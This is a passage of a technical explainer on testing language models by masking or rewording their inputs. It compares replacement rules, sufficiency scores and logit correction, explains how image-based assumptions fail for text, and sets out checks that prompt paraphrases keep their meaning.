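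In a transformer, each token gathers information from the others as a weighted average. In blocked attention, the tester sets the hidden token's weight to zero and rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to one. If three tokens have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the tester blocks the one with 0.3, the other two get 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. The visible tokens keep their original positions.

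To average over fillers, the tester weights the classifier's output for each possible filler w by how likely that filler is:

p(positive | visible words) = Σ p(w | visible words) · p(positive | sentence with w)

Suppose the second model gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "weak" 0.3 and "uneven" 0.2, and the classifier's probability of "positive" for the three sentences is 0.9, 0.1 and 0.4. The weighted average is 0.45 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.56, a sensible value for a reader who doesn't know how the sentence ends. The filled sentences do not all have the same correct label, so a flip on one of them is not a fault. The method is also slow. Even with only ten fillers per text, it took Hase and colleagues over ten times as long as the other rules.

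Many companies offer their models only through an API, which lets the tester send text and receive the model's output but normally gives no access to embeddings or attention. The tester can still delete words or replace them with a visible filler, such as a row of underscores or the made-up word "UNKWORDS", which Sridhar and colleagues used. If the API returns probabilities, the tester can average them over different fillers. Otherwise, the tester can count the answers over many fillers. The prompt can also explain that underscores stand for hidden words, but the base input then needs the same explanation so that the two prompts differ only in the masking.

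### Outputs that depend on the random seed

Texts masked with BERT's mask token are out-of-distribution for a classifier built from BERT. BERT learned to fill in mask tokens during its initial training, but developers turn it into a classifier by training it further on labelled texts, which normally contain none.

Other researchers had already objected to masked inputs because a tester can't tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues consider this objection too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for a given trained model, since the tester replaced some words and the output changed. Asking what the model would have done if masked texts had been familiar means asking about a different model, trained on different data.

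Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model has learned from data to treat as evidence. They imagine a BERT classifier that learned from a dictionary to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, so the output is the same whatever the word was. No dictionary entry contained the mask token, so the classifier did not learn this output from its training data. The output depends largely on design choices and on the random seed, a number that determines the random starting values and the order of the training examples.

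For example, suppose two copies of the classifier, trained with different seeds, both give "superb" a 0.98 probability of being positive. Given only the mask token, one copy gives 0.90 and the other 0.30. If importance is the fall in probability after masking, "superb" scores 0.08 in one copy and 0.68 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

Whether masking a text flips the model's answer can depend on the seed in the same way. A tester who can train the model several times with different seeds can check for this by repeating the test on each copy. The example is extreme because masking removes the whole input, whereas in a longer text the visible words still help determine the answer.

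### Comparing the rules

Hase and colleagues measured how much the replacement rule matters in ordinary texts. In SNLI, the model decides whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SST-2, it labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. For each dataset, they trained ten classifiers based on BERT and ten based on RoBERTa, a closely related model, each with a different seed. They then measured accuracy with a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the tokens hidden. They hid the same tokens under every rule, so differences in accuracy should come from the rule.

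Mask tokens and blocked attention preserved accuracy best. The table shows the largest lead the better of these two rules had over the third-best.

| Model and dataset | Largest lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| BERT, SNLI | 1.61 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 5.48 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 2.42 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 4.72 |

Some rules did much worse. With BERT on SST-2, accuracy was up to 10.45 points lower with zero embeddings than with mask tokens. With RoBERTa on SST-2, it was up to 4.72 points lower with deletion than with blocked attention. Averaging over fillers regularly scored more than ten points below the best rule.

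The last result is surprising because plausible fillers should produce the most natural sentences. Fillers can add false evidence, as "weak" would in the review above, but the set-up may also explain part of the result. For the other rules, the researchers used the majority answer over ten random masks per text, but they used only one mask for averaging because it was so slow. A majority over ten masks is usually more accurate than the answer from one, so the experiment is not a good reason to rule out averaging.

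Deletion also did poorly in a test by Sridhar and colleagues. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, and measured missingness bias as the shift in how often the model chose each option. When "UNKWORDS" replaced the hidden words, the bias was 0.161 on MedQA and 0.189 on MedMCQA. Deleting the words instead lowered the bias only slightly on MedQA, to 0.150, and raised it on MedMCQA, to 0.259. A tester therefore can't assume that deletion is neutral, even though words are easy to take out of a sentence, as Jain and colleagues point out.

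### Training on masked copies

If masked texts cause problems because they are unfamiliar, training on them should help. Hase and colleagues added a masked copy of every text, with its original label, to the training data. Each copy kept a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the tokens.

For BERT on SNLI, this raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between the rules. A gap of 2.23 points remained between blocked attention and zero embeddings when 80 percent of the tokens were hidden.

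This result also suggests that the rules originally differed because the model was unfamiliar with masked texts. Mask tokens and blocked attention preserve the positions of the visible words, which deletion does not, but this extra information is a less likely explanation for their lead, since deletion did about as well once the model knew masked texts. The researchers ran this check only with BERT on SNLI, where the original lead was smallest, so the larger gaps for RoBERTa may have other causes.

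The training lowered accuracy on complete texts by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. Accuracy fell most on Evidence Inference, from 58.81 to 57.35 percent, and rose on FEVER, a fact-checking collection, from 89.66 to 89.72 percent. These figures come from the best of ten training runs for each dataset.

Training a model on masked copies that keep their original labels need not make it overconfident, even when the mask has removed all the evidence for a label. In reply to this possible concern, Hase and colleagues argue that an ideal model would predict from whatever evidence is left. If nothing useful is left, the best it can do is reproduce how often each label occurs in the training data.

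Hase and colleagues recommend retraining the model if possible, then hiding text with deletion, mask tokens or blocked attention. If retraining is not possible, they recommend mask tokens or blocked attention. Retraining does not help a tester judging a model that is already in use.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Two standard scores measure how well a selection of words accounts for a model's answer. Let p be the probability of the answer that the model gave on the base input:

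sufficiency = p(full text) − p(only the selected words visible)

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(selected words hidden)

A good selection has low sufficiency, because the selected words alone preserve the model's confidence. It also has high comprehensiveness, because the confidence falls when those words are removed.

Suppose a classifier gives "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb" a 0.92 probability of being positive, and the selected words are "truly superb". If the probability is 0.88 with only these two words visible, sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04. If the probability is 0.25 with them hidden, comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.25 = 0.67.

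Both scores depend on the size of the selection, so Hase and colleagues average over several sizes. For sufficiency, they keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens, rounding up. If each of the ten words in the example is one token, they keep one, one, two and five words. With these selections, the probabilities are 0.80, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.90, which are falls of 0.12, 0.12, 0.04 and 0.02, so the average sufficiency is 0.075. For comprehensiveness, they hide the same percentages of the tokens.

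Since probabilities cannot exceed 1, these scores can understate changes in a very confident model. A fall from 0.999 to 0.99 is only 0.009, but the odds drop from 999:1 to 99:1. Hase and colleagues repeated part of their comparison using log odds and found similar trends.

The scores also depend on how the model reacts to masked text. After the model was trained on masked copies, sufficiency on SNLI worsened from −1.54 to 15.38 percentage points when random search chose the words. Comprehensiveness on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 55.78 to 31.62. Hase and colleagues explain that selections that push the confidence towards 0 or 1 are easier to find when the masked texts are unfamiliar to the model. A model that has never seen masked texts can therefore look easier to explain than one trained on them.

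Good sufficiency also doesn't prove that the model ignored the rest of the text. Hase and colleagues discuss an example from earlier critics, in which a model decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. For the sequence 8, 1, 8, 8, 1, a single 8 is enough to preserve the answer, so a search for the smallest sufficient selection returns one 8, even though the model may have counted every digit. Hase and colleagues blame the criterion for this, because the search correctly found the smallest selection that met it.

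### Confident answers from too little text

When a mask removes the evidence, the model's confidence should fall. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) tested for over-stability with a method called input reduction, which removes the word that matters least to the model's prediction, runs the model again, and repeats for as long as the answer stays the same. In one example, a model answered a question about a paragraph on the inventor Nikola Tesla. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model gave the same answer and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Experiments with people confirmed that the reduced texts did not contain enough information to support the answers.

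A confident answer to "did" does not show that the model relied only on that word in the full question. One-word questions are out of distribution, so the model has not learned to respond to them. The confidence is still a fault, especially if users may send incomplete questions.

The sufficiency scores of Hase and colleagues show something similar. On SNLI, their best search reached −1.65 points, so BERT was on average slightly more confident with the selected words than with the full text. The smallest selections contained about two tokens, too few for anyone to judge whether one sentence follows from another. After BERT was trained on masked copies, the score was 14.16, which means its confidence fell when most of the text was missing. On Evidence Inference, the score stayed near −20 even after this training. This high confidence may be justified, because a short passage from a long document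 can answer a question and hiding the rest can remove distractions.

Both research groups searched for the words that best preserved the answer, so their results don't show how often random masks would have the same effect.

A partial-input baseline tests whether a dataset contains clues that let a model find the answer without the full input. The tester trains a new classifier on a part of the input that should not be enough to find the answer. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used only the second sentence of each SNLI pair. The classifier was right about 67 percent of the time, compared with about 33 percent for guessing among the three labels. The people who wrote the sentences had left clues. They often used words such as "nobody" when asked to contradict the first sentence.

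Such a baseline proves that the dataset contains a shortcut, but not that a model trained on both sentences uses it. To find out, the tester has to hide the first sentence from that model and check whether it still answers confidently.

### Hiding a retrieved passage

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The language model should base its answer on these passages. A tester can check this by hiding them and comparing the model's answers with and without them. A difference suggests that the passages mattered if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

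An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have known the fact from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that a model can produce the same text by using the passage or by recalling the fact, so the output alone does not show which it did.

They instead compared the internal states of nine models run with and without 128-token Wikipedia passages. Some passages were old enough to be in the training data, and others came from a later period. A simple classifier used the difference between the two runs to separate these groups. Its score, the chance that it ranks a random passage from the training data above a random newer one, was between 0.71 and 0.95 depending on the model. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

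This method requires access to the model's internals. It detects whether the model probably saw the passage in training, but it does not identify the source of any single answer, because a model that saw a passage may still use the copy in the prompt. The signal also collapsed on one other benchmark. Part of the difference between the older and newer passages may reflect the age of the text rather than whether the model saw it, although the signal mostly remained when the researchers matched the passages by topic.

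A tester with only API access can avoid much of the problem by using passages about invented people or companies. The model cannot have learned facts about them in training, so if it still answers correctly without the passage, either it guessed or something else in the prompt revealed the answer.

### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues propose to leave both the replacement rule and the model alone and to correct the output. Their method, MCal, takes the logits z that the model computes for a masked input and replaces them with

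R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square matrix and b is a list of numbers, one for each class. Mathematicians call this an affine transformation. For a question with four answer options, W has 16 entries and b has four, so the correction consists of only 20 numbers.

To find these numbers, the researchers run the model on pairs of clean and masked inputs. They choose W and b so that the corrected prediction on each masked input matches the model's own answer on the clean one, so they need no labelled answers. The training objective is convex, which means every local optimum is also global, and standard methods reliably find the best correction of this form. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is hidden, they recommend fitting a separate correction for each proportion of hidden input.

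Suppose a model gives a masked brain scan logits of 1.0 for "tumor" and 1.8 for "healthy", which correspond to probabilities of 0.31 and 0.69. If masking tends to lower the "tumor" logit by 1.2, the correction can leave W neutral and add 1.2 to that logit. The new logits are 2.2 and 1.8, and the probability of "tumor" rises to 0.60.

The researchers tested MCal on images with a vision transformer, on text with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on tabular data with XGBoost. The table shows the bias for three of the eight datasets.

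| Dataset | Uncorrected | Retrained on masked inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| MedQA | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA | 0.189 | 0.152 | 0.0090 |

MCal had the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining did better. The comparison gave MCal an advantage, because the researchers fitted a separate correction for each fraction of the input hidden but retrained only one model for all fractions. They acknowledge that a single correction for all fractions typically does worse than retraining.

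Sridhar and colleagues conclude that missingness bias is often a superficial artefact of the model's output rather than the deep flaw others have thought it to be. The small size of the correction supports this conclusion, because if 20 numbers are enough to restore the usual proportion of each answer, masking must distort the logits in a fairly regular way.

But a fault that can be repaired at the output may have arisen earlier in the network. A mask could disturb every layer and still shift the logits by a nearly constant amount. The bias measure also misses flips that cancel out, so accuracy on masked inputs is better evidence. MCal did not lower this accuracy and sometimes raised it, but the gains were less dramatic than the fall in bias.

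MCal also can't recover information that is missing from the logits. Suppose two masked scans each get logits of 1.0 and 1.8, but the tumour is visible in one and covered in the other. The correction changes both answers to "tumor". For the covered tumour, this restores the clean answer without visible evidence, which is over-stability. A tester who uses MCal should therefore include variants that hide the relevant part and check that the corrected confidence is lower for them.

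The researchers also report that LIME and a similar method, SHAP, select words or regions with better sufficiency after the correction. Some of this improvement follows from the correction itself, because they fitted MCal to make the model give the same answer on masked inputs as on clean ones. Better sufficiency could therefore come from a better selection or just from a model that changes its answer less.

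Correcting the class shares does not guarantee trustworthy probabilities either. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) found that the kinds of input changes used to explain models systematically make their probability estimates unreliable, so that a model's confidence does not match its accuracy.

The main practical obstacle to using MCal is that it needs logits, which some APIs do not return. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, on selected MedQA questions, using the model's output logits. In one question about choosing a drug, the correction made the symptom "hematuria" (blood in the urine) more important to the answer and the anatomical term "suprapubic" less important. They consider the change medically plausible but say that experts would need to confirm it.

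The correction also grows quickly with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes it has about a million parameters, so it may overfit the sample of clean and masked pairs. The researchers suggest restricting W to its diagonal, which reduces the correction to 2,000 parameters. For a chatbot that writes free text, every token in the vocabulary is a class, so MCal is much easier to use when the model only chooses among a few fixed answers.

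## Which assumptions from images fail for text

Researchers developed many masking and distortion tests on photographs, and testers often apply them to text. These tests depend on six assumptions that usually hold for photographs but often fail for text.

### A small measured change keeps the meaning

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, usually between 0 and 255. If a tester changes each number by at most 2, people will hardly notice, so the correct label stays the same. The tester can therefore limit the change to each pixel and expect the same answer for every variant within that limit.

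For text, the closest equivalent is edit distance, the number of characters or words someone has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. It is a poor guide to meaning. "Give the patient 5 mg" and "Give the patient 50 mg" differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times higher. "The dose should be five milligrams" shares only the word "the" with the 5 mg instruction but means much the same.

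Counting changed tokens can give a nonzero distance between two identical texts, because the same string can often be split into tokens in several ways. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes "phantom edits", in which a language model changes the tokens but not the text they spell.

A tester should classify text edits by their effect on the correct answer, not by their size. For each base input, the tester can list the words that decide the answer, such as negations, numbers and units, then make one small edit that leaves those words alone and another that changes one. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) recommends the second kind, such as swapping a unit or a quantifier ("all" for "some"), because it found that language models fail on short, critical changes rather than on wordy rewrites. Certificates that count changed words have the same weakness as edit distance, because a guarantee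 against any one-word change also covers changing "safe" to "unsafe".

### The surroundings reveal what is missing

If a tester hides a patch of sky, the neighbouring patches show roughly what was there. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen et al., 2021) used this redundancy to train vision transformers to fill in pictures with most of their patches removed. Hiding 75 percent of the patches worked well, whereas BERT's training hid only 15 percent of the tokens in a text. The paper attributes the difference to information density: a model can often recover a missing patch from its neighbours without understanding the scene, but each word carries more meaning than a patch.

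*Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that the best masking rate for training depends on more than redundancy, so we can't conclude from these rates that a picture can lose five times as much as a text. Models the size of BERT-large did better on most tasks when trained with 40 percent of the tokens hidden than with 15 percent. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the score rose from 88.0 to 89.8. Even a model trained with 80 percent hidden kept about 95 percent of the usual performance after further training on each task.

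That model learned something useful even though its training text was too damaged for it to reconstruct the missing words. For each gap, it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,141 equally likely tokens, compared with 18 for the model trained at 15 percent.

Wettig and colleagues explain this by separating two effects of the masking rate. Hiding more tokens leaves less context for each prediction, but it also gives the model more predictions to learn from. To vary one without the other, they could, for example, run each text twice with a different 20 percent hidden each time, so the model predicted 40 percent of the tokens but never had more than 20 percent missing. The table shows accuracy on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs similar to SNLI.

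| Tokens hidden at a time | Tokens predicted | Accuracy (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 83.7 |
| 40% | 40% | 84.5 |
| 20% | 40% | 85.7 |
| 5% | 40% | 86.9 |

Hiding more text hurt the model, but predicting more of it helped, so a high masking rate during training can be best even if the hidden words are hard to replace.

The best masking rate also depends on the length of training and the task. Park, Lee and Kang (2026), in *UltraBERT*, trained models on trillions of tokens, until their results stopped improving. Classification got steadily worse for all three model sizes as the masking rate rose towards 50 percent, while searching for relevant documents worked best at 50 percent. They argue that earlier studies favoured high rates partly because models learn faster with them, an advantage that matters less in long training runs.

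A fairer comparison is to hide parts of both the images and the text from the same model. *Scaling Language-Image Pre-training via Masking* (2022) did this with a model that learns to match pictures with captions. Hiding half of each picture during training barely changed its accuracy on ImageNet (68.5 percent instead of 68.6), while hiding a random half of each caption lowered it from 68.2 to 66.0 percent. Captions are short, though, and longer texts may tolerate more masking. *Seeing What You Miss* (2022), which also trained one model on both inputs, settled on hiding 40 percent of the text and 80 percent of the image.

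All these rates apply to training, and a model may tolerate much less masking at test time. In the caption experiment, hiding 75 percent of each picture at test time lowered accuracy from 68.2 to 60.9 percent, even though the model had been trained on pictures with 75 percent hidden.

Newer vision-language models can stay nearly as accurate after losing many image tokens. In *When Language Overrules*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) removed a random 75 percent of the image tokens from LLaVA-1.5-7B, and its accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions fell from 73.4 to 70.6 percent. They didn't similarly delete words from the questions, so the experiment doesn't show that text tolerates less removal. Some questions may not need the image at all. In one group of questions from another test, accuracy rose from 15 to 20 percent when they removed the image completely.

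A tester who masks text should measure how much masking the texts being tested can tolerate instead of reusing a masking rate from training. The percentage of hidden tokens is not a sufficient measure, because many tokens carry little information. In *Data Efficient Masked Language Modeling for Vision and Language* (2021), 45 to 50 percent of the randomly masked caption tokens were punctuation or stop-words (very common words such as "the"). The tester should also count the hidden content words and ask people whether they can still answer from the remaining text.

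### A gap leaves the rest intact

Dropping patches from a vision transformer's input leaves the other patches in place, whereas deleting words shifts the rest of the text and often breaks its grammar. *RMCW* (2026), which tests whether a hidden statistical signature in generated text survives editing, gives an example of a news story with a random 20 percent of its words deleted. One sentence now contains "the strikes were carried President Barack Obama's direction". Most of the content is still there, but the model has to process a kind of text that people rarely write. The word positions have also changed, so the 101st word of the original, if it wasn't deleted, is now about the 81st.

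Deletion can also change the tokens of words that the tester did not touch. Tokenisers split text into tokens, and *Lost in Space* (2025) discusses some that include the space before a word in that word's token. If the tester deletes "Most" and the space after it from "Most critics agreed", "critics" loses its leading space and becomes a different token or splits into several. Capitalising "critics" to repair the sentence changes the tokens again.

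In *TokDrift*, Li, Deng and Nie (2025) measured the effect of such changes on models that write program code. They added spaces that the programming language ignores, or changed the style of names (for example, from "closestPair" to "closest_pair"), but removed nothing. In one program, the tokeniser split ".factorial" into ".factor" and "ial". With a space after the dot, "factorial" became a single token, and the model's translation of the program into another language changed from wrong to right.

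In a test of nine models at temperature zero, 6.09 percent of the outputs from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the most accurate model, changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. Under one rewrite rule the figure reached 60 percent, though a single rule may affect only a few programs. A researcher running a deletion test on text could take such flips as evidence that the deleted words mattered.

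One reason may be that models learn a word differently depending on how the tokeniser splits it. In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) compared character sequences that had just made it into a tokeniser's vocabulary with others that had just missed. They estimate that a model with 850 million parameters gives a sequence about 2.7 times as much probability if it is a single token as it would if it were split in two. In small models the factor reached 17.

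Testers can limit these side effects by deleting whole sentences or putting a placeholder in the gap. However, a placeholder reveals that something is missing, which may itself change the answer. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at noticing deleted lines and tried marking the gaps with ten underscores or the words "missing line". Whatever the replacement rule, the tester should tokenise the base input and the variant and record which tokens changed outside the gap. It also helps to include a control variant in which only the tokens change, for example through an extra space. If the control flips almost as many answers as the deletion does, the missing words probably aren't the main cause of the flips.

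### The tester knows the safe transformations in advance

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the tester mirrors it or trims its edges. Developers rely on this when they train image models on randomly cropped pictures, as He and colleagues did. With a few exceptions, the tester doesn't have to check each variant.

Few changes to wording preserve meaning this reliably. Reordering a shopping list is harmless, but reordering recipe steps may ruin the dish. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but describe different events. Shortening a text is no safer than reordering it. If a tester cuts "The tablets are safe for adults who do not drive" after "adults", the advice becomes dangerous for adults who drive.

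Program code is an exception because its grammar, unlike that of ordinary prose, determines which changes are safe. Li and colleagues could write 24 rewrite rules for Java and Python and apply them automatically, since extra spaces around most operators have no meaning in those languages.

For each transformation of a text, the tester should write down the condition under which the answer stays the same, such as "the order of the items does not matter". The tester then has to check equivalence for every variant, or at least for a random sample large enough to estimate how many are faulty, because a transformation that preserves the answer in one example may change it in another.

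### Severity can rise smoothly

A tester can blur photographs by increasing amounts and plot the model's accuracy at each level. ImageNet-C does this with five levels of severity. The tester can alter the image as gradually as needed, although the model's answers may still change abruptly, as they did in the tests with one-pixel shifts.

There is no intermediate text between "safe" and "not safe". Suppose a review has ten words, only one of which determines whether it is positive. If a tester hides three words at random, the chance of hiding the decisive one is 30 percent, and with five words it is 50 percent. Over many reviews, the share of answers that change may therefore rise smoothly, even though each answer changes abruptly when its decisive word is hidden. The smooth average can wrongly suggest that every review becomes gradually harder.

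More edits do not always make a text harder for the model. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) inserted spaces inside words and found that performance fell and then rose as the number of spaces increased, with the lowest point at a moderate number. This may be because the model treats a fully spaced text as a sequence of letters, whereas a partly spaced one contains misleading fragments. A tester who tried just two settings, a few spaces and the maximum, could miss the largest drop in performance.

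Deletion has somewhat more regular effects. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, the models were more likely to adapt their solution to the edited task when more of the prompt was deleted, but the relationship was weak.

The tester should report the number and type of edits instead of a single severity level. To find where the answer flips for each text, the tester can use nested variants, hiding one word, then the same word and a second, and so on. Repeating this with several random orders shows whether the flip depends on a particular word or on the number of words hidden.

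### Answers come from a fixed list

An image classifier returns one of a fixed set of labels, so a program can count flips by comparing the labels before and after the input changes. A chatbot may phrase the same answer as "Yes", "Yes, it is" or "That's correct", and an exact comparison would count each change of wording as a flip. A comparison based on shared words can miss a real flip, since two long answers may use mostly the same words but recommend different doses.

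The difficulty comes from free-text output rather than text input. A text classifier returns labels, just as an image classifier does, while a vision-language model may describe a photograph in free text.

Where possible, the tester should convert free text into something a program can check. Li and colleagues tested the code their models wrote and compared only whether it passed. For tasks in which the model had to explain a program in words, they had the model rewrite the program from its explanation and tested the result. This avoids judging the wording, but an error in rewriting the program can make a good explanation look bad. Comparing only whether the code passes also misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

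The flip rate was calculated only over the programs that a rewrite had changed. If a rule alters 50 of 200 programs and five results flip, the flip rate is 10 percent. Dividing by all 200 would give 2.5 percent and make the model look more stable than it is.

When a program can't test the answers, the tester needs a scorer that judges whether two texts give the same answer, and must check the scorer for errors too. Restricting the model to a few options makes the answers easier to count, but tests a different task from the one users give the model.

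### Exceptions on both sides

In some images, a few pixels decide the answer. On a digital display, moving one bar turns a 6 into a 9. If a scan is split into 196 patches, a small tumour may fit into one of them. Hiding a random 75 percent of the patches would then cover the tumour three times out of four, and the surrounding tissue can't reliably reveal it. Kaiming He and colleagues found that their model's reconstructions were sometimes plausible but different from the original, so a similar model might fill the gap with healthy tissue.

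Pictures of writing have the same problem as text. According to *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), an image of pure text contains more information than one of charts or geometric figures, which have more empty space. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) warns that rendering source code as an image can erase small punctuation marks. Mirroring such an image makes the writing unreadable, and a slight blur can hide a decimal point.

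Even in ordinary pictures, the choice of what to hide matters. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) identified a repetitive group of tokens, about 30 percent of the total, and removed it from LLaVA-1.5-7B's input. The average score rose from 52.7 to 53.7. Removing the same number of other tokens lowered it to 50.1, with the largest loss on tasks that depend on seeing details. *Bifocal* (2026) found that removing a few random tokens barely affected how well a model located an object named in a question, but removing the tokens most relevant to the question sharply reduced accuracy.

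A model can still give the same answer when much of a long, repetitive text is masked. If a contract mentions its end date five times and the tester hides each mention with a probability of 50 percent, all five disappear in only about 3 percent of variants. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested few-shot prompts, which contain several worked examples before the question, and found that an average of 65.3 percent of the characters could be removed without changing the content of the output. The share ranged from 38.4 percent for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. These figures come from a search for removable text, so deleting a random 65 percent would probably do more harm.

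A tester should therefore check how the evidence is spread across each input before choosing a method. The practices in the table are necessary for most texts, and sensible for images where the answer depends on a small detail.

| Assumption from images | Where it fails for text | What to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| A small measured change keeps the meaning | "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | Classify edits by their effect on the answer, and test small critical edits separately |
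| The surroundings reveal what is missing | The only decisive word is hidden | Measure tolerance on the texts at hand, count hidden content words and ask people what they can still answer |
| A gap leaves the rest intact | Later words move and neighbouring words split into other tokens | Compare the tokens outside the gap, and add a control that changes only the tokens |
| The tester knows the safe transformations in advance | Reordering the steps of a recipe | State a condition for each transformation and check the variants individually |
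| Severity can rise smoothly | "Not" is either present or absent | Report the number and type of edits, and use nested variants in several random orders |
| Answers come from a fixed list | "Yes" and "That's correct" | Test what the answer does where possible, or use a scorer whose errors are known |

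## Rewording a prompt and checking that its meaning is kept

A user who wants to know the largest planet may misspell the question, paste it with stray quotation marks, or mention first that it is for their daughter's homework. The model should give the same answer each time. To check this, a tester has to write variants that resemble what people and programs send, and confirm that each variant keeps the original meaning.

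### Kinds of rewording

Suppose the base input is "Which planet is the largest? A. Mars B. Jupiter C. Venus". The table shows ways to change it without changing the correct answer.

| Change | Example | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Typos and spacing | "Whcih planet is the lar gest?" | Hasty typing, or text copied from a scanned page |
| Padding | Five quotation marks before and after the prompt | Text pasted from a document or inserted by a program |
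| Format | "(1) Mars (2) Jupiter (3) Venus" | Prompt templates from different developers |
| Option order | "A. Venus B. Mars C. Jupiter" | Quizzes and surveys that shuffle their options |
| Irrelevant context | "I'm helping my daughter with her homework." | Users who explain their situation |
| Paraphrase | "Of these planets, which has the greatest size?" | Different people asking the same question |

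If the options move or get new labels, the tester has to compare the planets the model chooses, not the letters. In the table's new order, a model that changes from "B" to "C" has kept its answer, and one that repeats "B" has switched to Mars.

Extra context is harmless only if it has no bearing on the answer. The remark about homework shouldn't change which planet the model names as the largest, but it may be a good reason to explain the answer in simpler words.

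People or a language model can write the paraphrases. People's wording is more varied and, like real questions, sometimes vague or clumsy. People who see the original question tend to reuse its vocabulary, so testers can get more variety by describing a situation and letting people ask in their own words. A model can write thousands of paraphrases cheaply, but they will probably share one tidy style.

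The tester must also decide how strong each change should be. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applies 15 changes to published test sets, covering most of the kinds above but not option order. Its default setting gives each word a 50 percent chance of a typo, so about ten words in a twenty-word question are misspelt, which is more than most users would misspell. In tests on two large models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as typos increased, but the effect of padding was irregular. A tester with access to real user messages can count the errors in them and use a similar rate.

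Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2024) introduced the FormatSpread method in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* and showed that changing capitals, spaces or separators can significantly affect a model's performance. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) varied the instructions, examined whether the ranking of models stayed the same, and called for evaluating models with several prompts instead of one. According to Romanou and colleagues, most earlier studies of this kind tested smaller open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the few that included leading commercial models tried only a narrow set of changes or a single test set.

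### The equivalence check

Unsuitable edits caused many of the false alarms that Cho and colleagues found. An equivalence check can remove such variants before the test, in six steps:

1. Write down what a variant must preserve. Usually it must have the same correct answer as the base input and contain everything needed to find it.
2. Let a program reject obvious failures, such as variants identical to the base input or variants with different numbers.
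3. Show each base input and its variant to at least two judges, either people or models, who don't know how the tested model answered. Ask them separately whether the meaning is the same, whether all the conditions are still there and whether the wording has really changed.
4. Mix in a few variants that are wrong on purpose, to find out whether the judges notice.
5. Keep each variant, discard it, or keep it with a new correct answer.
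6. Have people inspect a random sample of the variants that passed. Report how many variants the check removed and how many faulty ones probably remain.

The tester should finish these steps before running the tested model. Otherwise, they may be tempted to look for flaws mainly in the variants the model got wrong.

### Checking typos and deleted words

Romanou and colleagues accepted a variant if it kept the same correct answer and all the information needed to find it. They concentrated on the four changes most likely to break this rule: typos, deleted stop-words, merged words and split words. For each of these changes on each of six test sets, GPT-5 judged 100 variants and three experts judged 35. The judges decided whether someone could still reliably reach the same answer. If not, they named the cause, such as a damaged formula or a lost negation.

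By GPT-5's count, five of the 2,400 variants were faulty and the other 99.8 percent kept the crucial information. Typical faults were splitting a phrase such as "greater than" or deleting a short word such as "of" that related two quantities. All five came from two test sets and two kinds of change. These combinations account for at most 400 of the variants, so their fault rate was at least 1.25 percent, compared with about 0.2 percent overall.

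The real fault rate may be higher. GPT-5's judgements agreed with the experts' in 94 percent of cases. Since GPT-5 rejected almost nothing, most disagreements were presumably over variants that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted. In that case, several percent of the variants may be faulty, and some accuracy losses in the benchmark are no larger than that.

### Checking whole paraphrases

In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) checked paraphrases of entire prompts. Their test set, ProtectionBench, has 285 prompts in which a person or animal faces little risk while an object is about to be damaged. In one, rain starts to fall on a spaniel in a waterproof coat and on an unframed watercolour, and the model has to say which it would deal with first.

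Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote each prompt once, with instructions to keep the numbers, the physical conditions and the order of the two actions, and not to add hazards, moral rules or a third option. Two models from other developers, GPT-5.6 Terra and GLM 5.3 Flash, then compared each rewrite with the original without seeing each other's verdicts. Each gave separate verdicts on whether the meaning was the same, whether the constraints of the task were intact, whether the English was natural and whether the wording had changed substantially.

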